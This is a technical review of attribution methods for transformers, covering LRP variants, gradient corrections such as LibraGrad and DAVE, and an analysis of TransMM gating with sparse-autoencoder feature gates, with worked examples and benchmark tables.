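Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, propose DynamicLRP, an LRP method that divides relevance in proportion to absolute values, as TransLRP does, but separately for each component. It has the same drawback as TransLRP, which is that a term that lowered the sum is treated as if it had raised it.

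### Feed-forward networks

A basic feed-forward network consists of two linear layers with an activation function between them. The linear layers follow the basic rule. Each output of the activation function depends on only one input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, call this the identity rule. In gradient form, the rule replaces the activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, which changes nothing for a ReLU.

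Most current transformers, however, use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which multiply the input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −2, SiLU multiplies by 0.12 and returns −0.24. Its slope there is −0.09, so gradient times input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. At an input of 4, SiLU returns 3.93 and gradient times input gives 4.21, which is only 7% too high.

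Llama and several other models use a gated network, SwiGLU, which computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them component by component. Gradient times input doubles the relevance at each such product, so a route through ten gated networks is overweighted by a factor of 1,024 relative to one that follows only the residual connections. AttnLRP's halving rule removes this error by giving each vector half of the relevance, although the equal split is a convention.

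ALTI-Logit, another method that Arras and colleagues examine, does not propagate relevance through the feed-forward networks. It reports each network's output as a separate contribution to the logit. The contributions still sum to the logit, but a token's contribution excludes whatever a feed-forward network computed from it.

Biases absorb part of the relevance, so Arras and colleagues suggest testing LRP code by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the logit.

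Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the logit and the sum of the scores on seven image models. The gap averaged 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216 for CP-LRP. On EVA2-S, one of the seven, it was 2.2 for AttnLRP and 1,233 for CP-LRP. EVA2-S uses gated networks and CP-LRP has no halving rule, so compounded doubling is a likely cause. A small gap doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that scores every input zero has a gap equal to the size of the logit. Gradient times input, for example, had an average gap of 8.3. Mehri and colleagues brought the gap to zero by correcting the gradients and counting each bias's contribution as a separate score.

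### Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for position. Some models add a learned position vector P_i to each word vector E_i before the first layer. Many current language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

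Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods drop the relevance that belongs to position. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of a word and a position. For learned position vectors it applies the addition rule to each component of the sum z_i = E_i + P_i:

R(P_i) = P_i / (E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)

The same rule covers fixed position vectors made of sines and cosines. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, position accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance. A method that reports only the relevance of E_i omits this share. Stopping one step earlier, at z_i, as Ali and colleagues did in their test of conservation, keeps the relevance of a token's position in its score.

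With rotary encoding, the usual rules treat the rotation as a fixed matrix and pass all the relevance on to the original query or key. PA-LRP treats the rotation as one of two factors in a product and gives it half of the relevance of the rotated query q̃_i and key k̃_i:

R(rotation_i) = ½ R(q̃_i) + ½ R(k̃_i)

PA-LRP credits half of the relevance to the token at position i and adds up these credits across all layers. The other half continues downward as usual. In an upper layer, the vector at position i is a mixture of many tokens, and the usual rules would trace all of its relevance back to them. The total relevance was already complete under those rules, so PA-LRP only changes which tokens receive it. The rule needs a method that sends relevance to queries and keys, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP.

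The rotation always receives half the relevance, regardless of how much position mattered. When positions are counted from zero, the first token's rotation changes nothing, yet it still receives half.

Bakish and colleagues show that position can be essential by constructing a two-token model whose output depends only on position. They consider it a failure that existing LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero. These scores don't fully explain the output, though they are arguably correct as a measure of which words mattered, since the words had no effect in this model.

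The tests on language models compare PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a version that uses only the positional part. The reported metrics are the insertion score and an error measured as the squared difference from the original output.

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
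| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Error (lower is better) | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | Error (lower is better) | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP in every row, but most of its insertion gains are small. The largest improvement is on TinyLlama, where the error falls by 39%. Bakish and colleagues report 51% in their text, but that figure is for the position-only version.

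The positional rules may not be the main reason for these gains. PA-LRP also discards negative relevance when it adds up the layers. When Bakish and colleagues removed this aggregation step, the insertion score on Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's score. On DeiT, PA-LRP identified unimportant patches better than AttnLRP at all three model sizes, but it did worse in three of six comparisons when the most relevant patches were removed first.

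### Running the rules as one backward pass

Most of these rules fit the shortcut already used for CP-LRP, R(x) = x·g, where g is a modified gradient. Besides holding the LayerNorm scale constant, the programmer replaces the slopes of the activation functions and halves the gradient at products. One ordinary backward pass then gives g. Arras and colleagues prove that this works for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The formula also avoids dividing by small sums at residual connections, since g passes through an addition unchanged. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut to find which variables drive a forecasting model.

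The calculation is fast. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds for their LRP method, compared with 0.017 for gradient times input and 0.024 for a prediction. Unlike in leave-one-out, the number of passes does not grow with the number of tokens.

Memory is often the tighter limit, because the backward pass needs activations from every layer. A standard remedy is to store only some of them and recompute the rest. With 64 layers, one can store the activations at every eighth layer and recompute the others eight layers at a time. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to the documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP. The documentation also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

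LXT needs adapted code for each model family. DynamicLRP avoids this by assigning rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for computing gradients. This graph lacks some of the values LRP needs. For example, PyTorch doesn't store the terms of a sum because the gradient doesn't depend on them, but DynamicLRP needs those terms to divide the relevance.

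To solve this, the method postpones the division. When it reaches an addition, it continues down the graph until it finds stored values, recomputes the missing terms from them, and then sends the relevance down the path it has already explored. This uses more memory but increases computing time by at most a constant factor. In a standard vision transformer, 224 of 779 operations can require these extra steps.

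Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for images, text and sound, and found rules for 31,440 of their 31,465 operations. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were instances of a splitting operation in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Having a rule for an operation doesn't guarantee that the rule gives a faithful result.

They also compared speed and memory on a vision transformer:

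| Method | Images per second | Peak memory (GB) | Area between removal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 59.9 | 2.1 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 | 1.46 |

The equal areas are expected, because Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP's rules for vision models. Both methods were much slower than gradient times input, whereas the LRP method timed by Ali and colleagues was not. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to running time.

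### Correcting the gradient directly

LibraGrad reaches nearly the same rules by modifying the gradient. It treats attention weights, LayerNorm scales and the gates inside GELU and SiLU as constants, and it halves the gradient in gated networks. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input treats attention as CP-LRP does and gated products as AttnLRP does. The language-model comparisons of CP-LRP and AttnLRP don't include this combination.

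Mehri and colleagues tested the combination on image models by removing the most relevant patches first, using a score where higher is better. On EVA2-S, it scored 64.1, against 63.5 for AttnLRP and 48.0 for CP-LRP. Averaged over seven models, the scores were 45.1, 44.9 and 39.8. Sending relevance through the softmax brought no overall advantage in this test, although results for individual models differed by more than ten points in both directions.

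The best results came from FullGrad+, which computes gradient times input at every layer, adds the resulting maps together and includes the biases. The corrections raised its average from 40.6 to 64.2, but raised TransMM's only from 48.7 to 51.5. Because FullGrad+ adds maps from several layers, its scores no longer sum to the logit, so the best-performing version does not conserve relevance.

To see which corrections mattered, Mehri and colleagues removed them from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S:

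| Version | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| Without the activation correction | 71.6 |
| Without bias terms | 71.5 |
| Without halving in gated networks | 67.0 |
| Without constant attention weights | 65.2 |
| Without a constant LayerNorm scale | 49.9 |
| Without constant attention weights or LayerNorm scale | 61.2 |
| No corrections | 48.0 |

LayerNorm matters most, as in the tests by Ali and colleagues. But removing the attention correction as well raises the score from 49.9 to 61.2, so the errors interact and one cannot judge each rule in isolation. The biases barely change the ranking, though they affect the total.

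*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar corrections by splitting each layer's gradient into two parts. It writes the layer as F(X) = L(X)·X + B, where B is a bias and L(X) is a linear map that depends on the input. In an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. The first part of the gradient holds L(X) fixed, and the second measures how L(X) changes with the input. For SiLU at −2, the slope of −0.09 is the sum of 0.12 from the first part and −0.21 from the second. DAVE keeps only the first part, which for attention, LayerNorm and activation functions gives the same result as LibraGrad's constants.

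DAVE then repeats the calculation on 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the resulting maps back and averages them. This suppresses grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches, but it requires 50 backward passes instead of one.

Wróbel and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring point lay on the object. DAVE scored 60% on ViT-B and 66% on DeiT-III-B, compared with 58% and 54% for AttnLRP. Averaging alone does not explain DAVE's advantage in this test, since SmoothGrad, which averages ordinary gradients over noisy copies, scored 34% on ViT-B, compared with 33% for gradient times input. But TransLRP placed more of its total relevance inside the object's bounding box on ViT-B, 81% compared with DAVE's 79%. Both tests measure how well a method locates objects. Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels from least to most relevant on two models,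 and DAVE preserved the predicted class best on both.

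## What a weight on a source token does to the result

The gates that multiply source tokens' shares change the explanation but not the model. Researchers compute these gates in very different ways, but the algebra below applies to all of them.

### How a gate enters the calculation

In TransMM, the entry M_ij measures how much receiving token i takes from source token j in one layer, so column j holds everything that tokens take from j there. Let D be a diagonal matrix with the gates d_j on its diagonal. Then M·D multiplies column j by d_j, and the update becomes

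R ← R + M·D·R

As long as no gate is negative, gating each head's matrix gives the same result as gating the average over heads.

In a model with one attention layer, R ends as I + M·D, so the gate multiplies each token's score directly. With two layers, the result is

(I + M₂D₂)(I + M₁D₁) = I + M₁D₁ + M₂D₂ + M₂D₂M₁D₁

Each term again represents a set of routes. For each attention step, a route includes the gate of the token it leaves, and it includes no gate for a layer where it stays in place.

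In the earlier example with a CLS token and two patches, CLS took 0.4 from patch one and 0.2 from patch two in the second layer, and the patches scored 0.66 and 0.44. Now suppose that the second layer has a gate of 0.5 on patch one and a gate of 2 on patch two. CLS then takes 0.2 and 0.4 of the rows that R held for the patches after the first layer, and its own row becomes

[1, 0.2, 0.1] + 0.2·[0, 1.1, 0.3] + 0.4·[0, 0.1, 1.1] = [1, 0.46, 0.60]

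The two patches have swapped ranks, but each score changed by a smaller factor than its gate. Patch one kept 70% of its score under a gate of 0.5, and patch two's score rose 36% under a gate of 2. The table shows the results for other gates.

| Gates on patches one and two | Gated layer | Patch one | Patch two | Patch one's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66 | 0.44 | 60% |
| 0.5 and 2 | First | 0.53 | 0.68 | 44% |
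| 0.5 and 2 | Second | 0.46 | 0.60 | 43% |
| 2 and 2 | Second | 1.12 | 0.78 | 59% |
| 2 and 2 | Both | 1.44 | 1.16 | 55% |
| 1 and 0 | Second | 0.64 | 0.22 | 74% |

In the last row, a gate of zero masks patch two in the second layer, yet the patch keeps half of its score. That half had already moved to CLS and patch one in the first layer, when they attended to patch two. The mask also lowers patch one's score by 0.02, because patch two contained some of patch one's content. Removing patch two completely would require a gate of zero in both layers.

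A gate in a later layer therefore acts on whatever has collected at a position in the network. When the second layer gates patch one, it scales the row [0, 1.1, 0.3], and 21% of that row came from patch two. This percentage assumes that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, in proportion to the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema state this assumption for rollout, and TransMM shares it.

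Whether the mixing is a problem depends on what the gate is supposed to describe. A gate computed from the vector at that position in that layer describes the mixture, so it makes sense to scale the whole mixture. Jo and colleagues' method instead applies one Grad-CAM score per patch in every layer. In the upper layers, a high score for one patch then also increases the weight of whatever that position has taken in from its neighbours.

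### Equal gates still change the result

Equal gates on all tokens do not cancel out when the scores are turned into shares. With a gate of 2 on both patches in the second layer, the scores are 1.12 and 0.78, and the split moves from 60/40 to 59/41.

Each ungated score is the sum of two parts. In the first layer, CLS receives 0.2 and 0.1 from the patches, and the residual path carries these amounts upward, unaffected by the second layer's gate. In the second layer, CLS receives another 0.46 and 0.34, and the gate doubles only these amounts. They are split more evenly between the patches than the first-layer amounts, so doubling them makes the total split more even.

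The shift is small here, but it grows with the number of gated layers. If both layers have the same gate g on both patches, the scores are

patch one: 0.6g + 0.06g²
patch two: 0.3g + 0.14g²

The first term covers routes with one attention step, and the second covers routes with two. Above g = 3.75, patch two scores higher than patch one. At g = 4, patch one scores 3.36 and patch two scores 3.44, the same as when the model's logits are multiplied by 4. In TransMM, a uniform gate on all tokens in all layers has the same effect as rescaling the logits, because both multiply every M by the same number.

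This complicates comparisons between gated and ungated attributions. If gating improves a faithfulness score, the gates may have picked out the right tokens, or they may only have changed the balance between attention and the residual path. A useful control would replace all the patch gates with their average.

Šula, whose gates multiply TransMM's matrices, limits the problem by fixing the CLS token's gate at 1 and centring the others so that a typical patch also gets 1. The gates are symmetric on a multiplicative scale, so if the smallest possible gate is 0.1, the largest is 10. But those two average 5.05, so symmetric gates can still raise the overall level of attention.

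### How gates compound

If every gate lies between 1/c and c, the weight of a route that takes an attention step in each of k gated layers is multiplied by a factor between c^−k and c^k. With c = 10 and three gated layers, that factor can be anywhere from one thousandth to a thousand. Šula's validation runs include values of c up to 50, and at c = 50 three gated layers can raise or lower a route's weight by a factor of up to 125,000.

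A route reaches these limits only if every token it leaves in the gated layers has an extreme gate. This is easiest when the route leaves the same token repeatedly, as when a patch attends to itself before CLS attends to it. Suppose both layers of the example have a gate of 0.1 on patch one and 10 on patch two. The scores become 0.08 and 5.12. The weight of the route from patch two to itself and then to CLS rises from 0.02, less than 5% of the patch's score, to 2, or 39%. The route from patch two through patch one keeps its weight of 0.12 because its two gates multiply to 1.

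Large gates thus favour long paths, which may be the least reliable part of the calculation. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) criticises rollout for adding up influence over all paths. In deep models, signals can weaken over many layers and token vectors can become more alike, so the sum may include a lot of noise. TransMM adds up the same set of paths. Its small matrix entries normally limit the contribution of long paths, but repeated gates above one can undo this.

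*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026) presents a version of Šula's method and reports how the range affects the results on ImageNet validation images, with gating at layers 3, 4 and 9.

| c | Possible factor on a route with three gated steps | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
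| 2 | 1/8 to 8 | 0.340 | 0.321 | 8.149 |
| 5 | 1/125 to 125 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 8.139 |
| 10 | 1/1,000 to 1,000 | 0.409 | 0.360 | 8.305 |
| 20 | 1/8,000 to 8,000 | 0.426 | 0.360 | 8.515 |

Beyond c = 5, SaCo keeps rising while pixel flipping gets worse. Pixel flipping uses only the order of the patches, not the sizes of their scores, so the wider gates must have made that order worse by this measure. As the gates widen, they concentrate the scores in a few patches, and SaCo depends more on whether the top group matters most and less on mistakes among the other groups. That could explain why the two measures diverge, but the sweep does not test it.

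Gating three layers also gave a higher Faithfulness Correlation than gating the best single layer. The values were 0.414 versus 0.357 on chest X-rays, 0.527 versus 0.515 on endoscopy images, and 0.360 versus 0.336 on ImageNet. The three layers may contribute different information, or the gain may come from the wider total range. Giving a single layer a gate with the same total range would help separate these explanations.

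### What gating does to conservation

A gate can break conservation in LRP but not in TransMM, because TransMM's scores never added up to the logit. In the small attention head with values of 2 and 4 and an output of 2.5, CP-LRP gave the two source tokens relevances of 1.5 and 1.0. Multiplying these by gates of 0.5 and 2 gives 0.75 and 2.0, which sum to 2.75 instead of 2.5.

Gating changes the total relevance from Σ_j R_j to Σ_j d_j R_j, where R_j is the relevance of token j and d_j is its gate. The two totals are equal only if the average gate, weighted by relevance, is 1. If some relevances are negative, the total can change sign even when every gate is positive. For example, gates of 0.5 and 2 turn relevances of 6 and −4 into 3 and −8, which changes the total from 2 to −5.

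The layers below pass on the wrong total. For instance, the corrections that Chefer and colleagues make in TransLRP's LRP pass only match each sum to the one from the layer above, so if a gate raised the sum from 1 to 1.1 partway down, every later step would preserve 1.1. Gating the finished matrices after the LRP pass avoids this.

One can restore the total by putting the gates into the denominator as well:

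R(v_j) = Σ_i (d_j A_ij v_j / Σ_k d_k A_ik v_k) R(y_i)

In the small head, the tokens now receive 0.68 and 1.82, which sum to 2.5. Only the ratio between gates matters in this formula, so equal gates cancel, and gates of 0.5 and 2 have the same effect as gates of 1 and 4.

But the sum of 2.5 is no longer very informative about the head. The gated shares are those of a different head, with values of 1 and 8, whose output would be 2.75. Normalisation scales these shares to sum to the real head's output, so checking that the relevance adds up would not reveal a problem, whatever the gates were.

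Normalisation can also reverse the signs of the scores. For the tokens with relevances of 6 and −4, gating gave 3 and −8, which sum to −5. Restoring the original total of 2 means multiplying both by −0.4, which gives −1.2 and 3.2. The token that raised the output now appears to have lowered it, and vice versa.

Methods that multiply matrices can also normalise, by scaling each row of I + M·D to sum to one. Every row of the final product then sums to one as well. In the two-patch example without gates, the CLS token's score for itself is 0.48, and the patches score 0.30 and 0.22. With a gate of 2 on both patches in the second layer, the three scores become 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28. The total is still one, but the patches' part of it has grown from 0.52 to 0.65. A heatmap usually leaves out the CLS token's score for itself, so a reader would not see this shift. Patch one's share of the patch total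 still falls slightly, from 58% to 57%, so equal gates can change the patches' relative scores even when normalising the rows keeps the total fixed.

Normalising M·D before adding the identity would cancel equal gates on all source tokens. But it would also discard the size of M, which reflects how strongly attention in that layer affects the output, so a layer with almost no effect would count as much as one with a large effect.

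### The identity term in Šula's formula

The gate described so far acts only on attention. In the formula from Šula's thesis, it also acts on part of the residual path.

TransLRP has the identity inside each layer's matrix, while Chefer and colleagues moved it into the update for TransMM, so each method counts the residual path once. The thesis does both. It defines the matrix as I + M, multiplies this by D, and then adds the old R as well:

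R ← R + (I + M)·D·R = (I + D + M·D)·R

Without gates, D is the identity and the factor becomes 2I + M = 2(I + M/2). Apart from an overall constant, this is TransMM with a uniform gate of one half in every layer. It halves the weight of a route with two attention steps relative to a route with one. The scores in the example change from 0.66 and 0.44 (a 60/40 split) to 1.26 and 0.74 (63/37).

Doubling the residual path does not clearly make the results wrong, since halving all the logits would produce the same split between the identity and M, and no principle determines what that split should be. But these equations describe a different baseline from the published TransMM.

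Gating the identity also changes the content that stays at position j. TransMM with M·D passes this content to the next layer unchanged, whatever the gate. In the thesis's formula, a gated layer multiplies it by 1 + d_j, compared with 2 for a neutral gate. With c = 10, the factor relative to a neutral patch lies between 0.55 and 5.5. Suppression is therefore weak, because even a gate of zero would leave half of the residual content, but amplification remains strong. Over three gated layers, the content of a patch that no other token attends to can be amplified 166 times relative to a neutral patch. The amplified content then reaches later layers even if they have no gates.

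The table shows patch one's share of the patch total under three formulas, to separate the two changes. The gates are 0.5 and 2, as before. The middle row doubles the residual path without gating it.

| Factor in the gated layer | No gates | Gates in first layer | Gates in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I + M·D (TransMM) | 60% | 44% | 43% |
| 2I + M·D | 63% | 49% | 44% |
| I + D + M·D (thesis) | 63% | 39% | 44% |

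In the first layer, doubling the residual path weakens the gates, and gating the identity more than offsets this. In the second layer, which is the last, the two lower rows agree because only the CLS row counts and the CLS token's gate is 1, so gating the identity changes nothing. The formula therefore matters most for gates in early and middle layers, where most of the best-performing gates in the ImageNet sweep were.

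The equations may not match the program that produced the results. *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), a walk-through of TransMM's code, initializes R to the identity and adds the product of the attention map and R, with no identity in the map. Adding a column gate to that code would give I + M·D. *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), the project page for the thesis, describes the gated result only as TransMM times the gate, which fits either version. Šula has published the code, and the lines that build the matrix and update R would show which version it uses.

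If the experiments followed the thesis's equations, the gated and ungated versions share the doubled residual path, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the gain would combine the effects of reweighting attention and reweighting the content that stays in place. Running the same gates with the identity outside the gated matrix would show how much each contributes.

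## Weights computed from gradients

TransMM multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class logit. Feature-gradient gating, the method in Šula's thesis, adds another gradient-based factor. This factor is a gate on each patch's column, computed from how the content of that patch's vector affects the logit.

### From a patch's vector to its gate

The calculation starts from x, the vector that the residual connections carry from layer to layer at a patch's position. Šula describes its content with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas many SAE features respond to one recognisable pattern, such as fur or printed text. The encoder turns the 768 numbers in x into activations f_k for 49,152 features, most of which are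 zero. The decoder holds a direction w_k for each feature, and the weighted sum of these directions approximates the original vector:

x ≈ Σ_k f_k w_k

A backward pass gives g, the gradient of the class logit with respect to x. The dot product w_k·g measures how fast the logit changes as feature k becomes more active. Multiplying it by the activation and adding up all the features gives the patch's score:

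s = Σ_k (w_k·g) f_k

Suppose a patch's vector has two components and two active features: an eye feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and a grass feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1. If g = (1, −2), the logit rises by 1 for each unit of the eye feature and falls by 1 for each unit of the grass feature. The patch's score is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1.

Next, the method compares each score with those of the other patches in the image:

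ŝ = (s − median) / (1.4826·MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts ŝ in units of standard deviations if the scores follow a normal distribution. The gate is then

d = exp(ln c · tanh(κŝ))

where c is the largest possible gate and κ controls how quickly the gate approaches its limits. With c = 10 and κ = 0.5, a patch at the median gets a gate of 1, a patch one standard deviation above it gets 2.9, and a patch one standard deviation below it gets 0.35.

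Šula chose the median because most patches should have few active features and therefore score near zero. But the thesis's SAEs for medical images keep the 128 largest activations for every patch, so the sparsity is across features, and no patch is inactive in this sense. The median still resists outliers. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* reports that it worked better on chest X-rays than scaling by the mean and standard deviation or by the minimum and maximum. Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat published this shorter version of the work at CVPR's 2026 workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?*

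Because the gates are centred on the median, about half of the patches in every image get a gate below 1, even if all of them support the class. Dividing by the MAD gives the gates the same spread in every layer, whether the patches differ a little or a lot. One benefit of the division is that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the gates, although it does change TransMM's own matrices.

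### Results on three image models

Šula tested the method on two vision transformers fine-tuned for medical images and on CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. The first medical model was fine-tuned on COVID-QU-Ex, a dataset of 33,920 chest X-rays of people with COVID-19, people with other kinds of pneumonia, and healthy people. It classifies 95.4% of the test images correctly. The second identifies which of six anatomical landmarks appears in endoscopy images from the Hyperkvasir dataset. CLIP picks the right ImageNet class for 72.7% of images without any training on that task, and Šula tested the gates on 10,000 ImageNet images.

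Šula trained new SAEs for the medical models and used existing ones for CLIP. All the gates act on three layers, with settings chosen on separate validation images. The table compares plain TransMM with gated versions on the test images. For the shuffled gates, Šula randomly reassigned the decoder's directions among the features.

| Dataset | Gates | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
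|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | None | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| COVID-QU-Ex | Real | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| COVID-QU-Ex | Shuffled | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Hyperkvasir | None | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| Hyperkvasir | Real | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| Hyperkvasir | Shuffled | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| ImageNet | Real | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| ImageNet | Shuffled | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

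The real gates did best in all nine comparisons. On X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet respectively, SaCo rose by 10%, 30% and 35%, Faithfulness Correlation rose by 43%, 10% and 14%, and the pixel-flipping area fell by 10.8%, 1.8% and 3.5%. The areas depend on the model and the number of patches, so they are comparable only within a dataset. Since pixel flipping uses only the order of the patches, the result on X-rays shows that the gates improved the ranking there as well as increasing the differences between scores.

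The small improvement in pixel flipping on endoscopy images was not statistically significant. Šula's test treats the scores of the two methods as independent samples, but both methods explained the same images. A paired test, which compares the scores image by image, would probably detect smaller differences.

The thesis reports that the real gates scored higher than the shuffled ones in SaCo by 7.3% on X-rays, 8.9% on endoscopy images and 39.3% on ImageNet. The first two figures are absolute differences multiplied by 100, while the third is a relative difference. The relative differences are 16.8%, 15.7% and 39.3%, and the absolute differences are 0.073, 0.089 and 0.095. The absolute advantage is therefore about the same on every dataset, and the relative advantage is larger on ImageNet mostly because the SaCo scores there are low.

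The size of the gain on endoscopy images is uncertain. *Feature-Gradient Attribution* gives an earlier SaCo of 0.727 for the gated version, which is 0.223 above plain TransMM. The thesis gives 0.656, which is only 0.152 above the same baseline.

### Which layers to gate, and how strongly

Before the final test, Šula gated one layer at a time and then tried several sets of layers. The table shows how much each measure improved over plain TransMM on the validation images, with c = 10 and κ = 0.5.

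| Dataset | Gated layers | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | Best single layer (3) | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| COVID-QU-Ex | 2, 3 and 4 | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| Hyperkvasir | Best single layer (4) | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| Hyperkvasir | 4, 6 and 7 | 31% | 14% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Best single layer (9) | 24% | 4% | 2% |
| ImageNet | 5, 6 and 10 | 40% | 12% | 4% |

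Using three layers did better than using one in every case, though gates that compound over three layers also have a wider total range. Šula suggests that neighbouring layers provide complementary information, and that middle layers work best because their features are already meaningful but still tied to a place in the image. The evidence for this is mixed. On X-rays, layers 2, 3 and 4 did better than the more widely spaced 3, 6 and 9, but they are early layers rather than middle ones. On ImageNet, the best set included layer 10, four layers above the next highest in the set.

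The workshop version uses layers 3, 4 and 9 for the same CLIP model. The thesis did not test this set, and none of its five candidate sets for ImageNet included layer 3. The best layers in each version are therefore the best of a small selection, and are weak evidence of where CLIP stores the relevant information.

The best gate strength also varied between datasets. Near the median, the gate is roughly c^(κŝ), so its strength depends on κ as well as c. These are the gates that result from the settings in the final test:

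| Dataset | c | κ | One standard deviation below the median | One above | Three above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 19.7 | 49.0 |
| Hyperkvasir | 10 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.96 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.90 | 8.04 |

The endoscopy gates barely change a typical patch, but SaCo still improved by 30%. The X-ray gates are extreme and produced the largest improvements in Faithfulness Correlation and pixel flipping.

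A larger c generally raised SaCo, but its effect on the other measures depended on the experiment. In the workshop version's ImageNet tests, raising c from 5 to 20 made pixel flipping worse. In the thesis, the strongest setting on ImageNet (c = 50) improved pixel flipping by 6.2% and SaCo by 51.4%, but it improved Faithfulness Correlation by only 3.5%, compared with 9.8% at c = 2. The two versions gate different layers, which may explain why a different measure suffered in each. In both, tuning the gate on SaCo alone would lead to a setting that did worse on another measure.

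### The autoencoder nearly drops out of the score

Šula's reason for using an SAE is that a raw gradient mixes relevant and irrelevant content. If a patch shows both a dog's eye and some grass, the SAE separates them into two features. The score, however, adds the features together again. Rearranging the sum gives

s = Σ_k (w_k·g) f_k = g · Σ_k f_k w_k = g·x̂

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, leaving out any constant that the decoder adds. In the example with the eye and the grass, x̂ = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with g = (1, −2) is 2.6 − 1.6 = 1, the same score as before.

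The workshop version's supplement includes this derivation, which implies that the score depends on the features only through the vector they add up to. Two SAEs that produce the same reconstruction therefore produce the same gate, even if one has features for eyes and grass and the other has meaningless features. If the reconstruction is perfect, the score is g·x, which is gradient times input applied to a vector in the middle of the network.

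Gradient times input could improve TransMM without an SAE. A patch's g·x can be negative, so it keeps the evidence against a class, whereas TransMM discards it. It also accounts for the feed-forward networks above, which TransMM leaves out. But gradient times input has errors at the softmax and LayerNorm. Subtracting the median removes an error that is the same for all patches, but not errors that differ between them. A simple way to test whether these errors matter for the gate would be to hold the attention weights and LayerNorm scales constant, as LibraGrad does.

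A gate based directly on g·x is therefore the decisive comparison for the claim that SAE features improve the attribution. The workshop version calls it the Direct baseline. If e = x − x̂ is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the two scores are related by

g·x = g·x̂ + g·e

If the true vector in the example is (2.7, 0.7), the Direct score is 2.7 − 1.4 = 1.3, and the difference of 0.3 comes from the error e = (0.1, −0.1), the part of the vector that the chosen combination of features missed. The supplement describes this difference as gradients in directions orthogonal to the learned features, which is doubtful because 49,152 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions would normally leave no direction orthogonal to them all.

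The quality of the SAEs gives a rough idea of how similar the two gates should be. In the thesis, the SAEs for the gated layers explain 91% to 94% of the variance on X-rays, about 95% to 96% on endoscopy images and 99% on ImageNet. If the gradient were unrelated to the SAEs' errors, the Direct and SAE scores would have a correlation of at least 0.95 on X-rays and more than 0.99 on ImageNet. The scores could differ more than this, because the logit can be very sensitive to a small error in some directions. Some of the SAEs also normalise each vector before encoding it, which can change the relative scale of the patches.

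Neither the thesis nor the supplement gives faithfulness scores for the Direct gate. If the Direct gate matched the SAE gate, there would be no reason to train SAEs to improve the map. If it did worse, the reconstruction would be removing something harmful, which could be noise unrelated to meaningful concepts. Another useful control would be to reconstruct x equally well with principal components, which are directions chosen only for the variance they capture.

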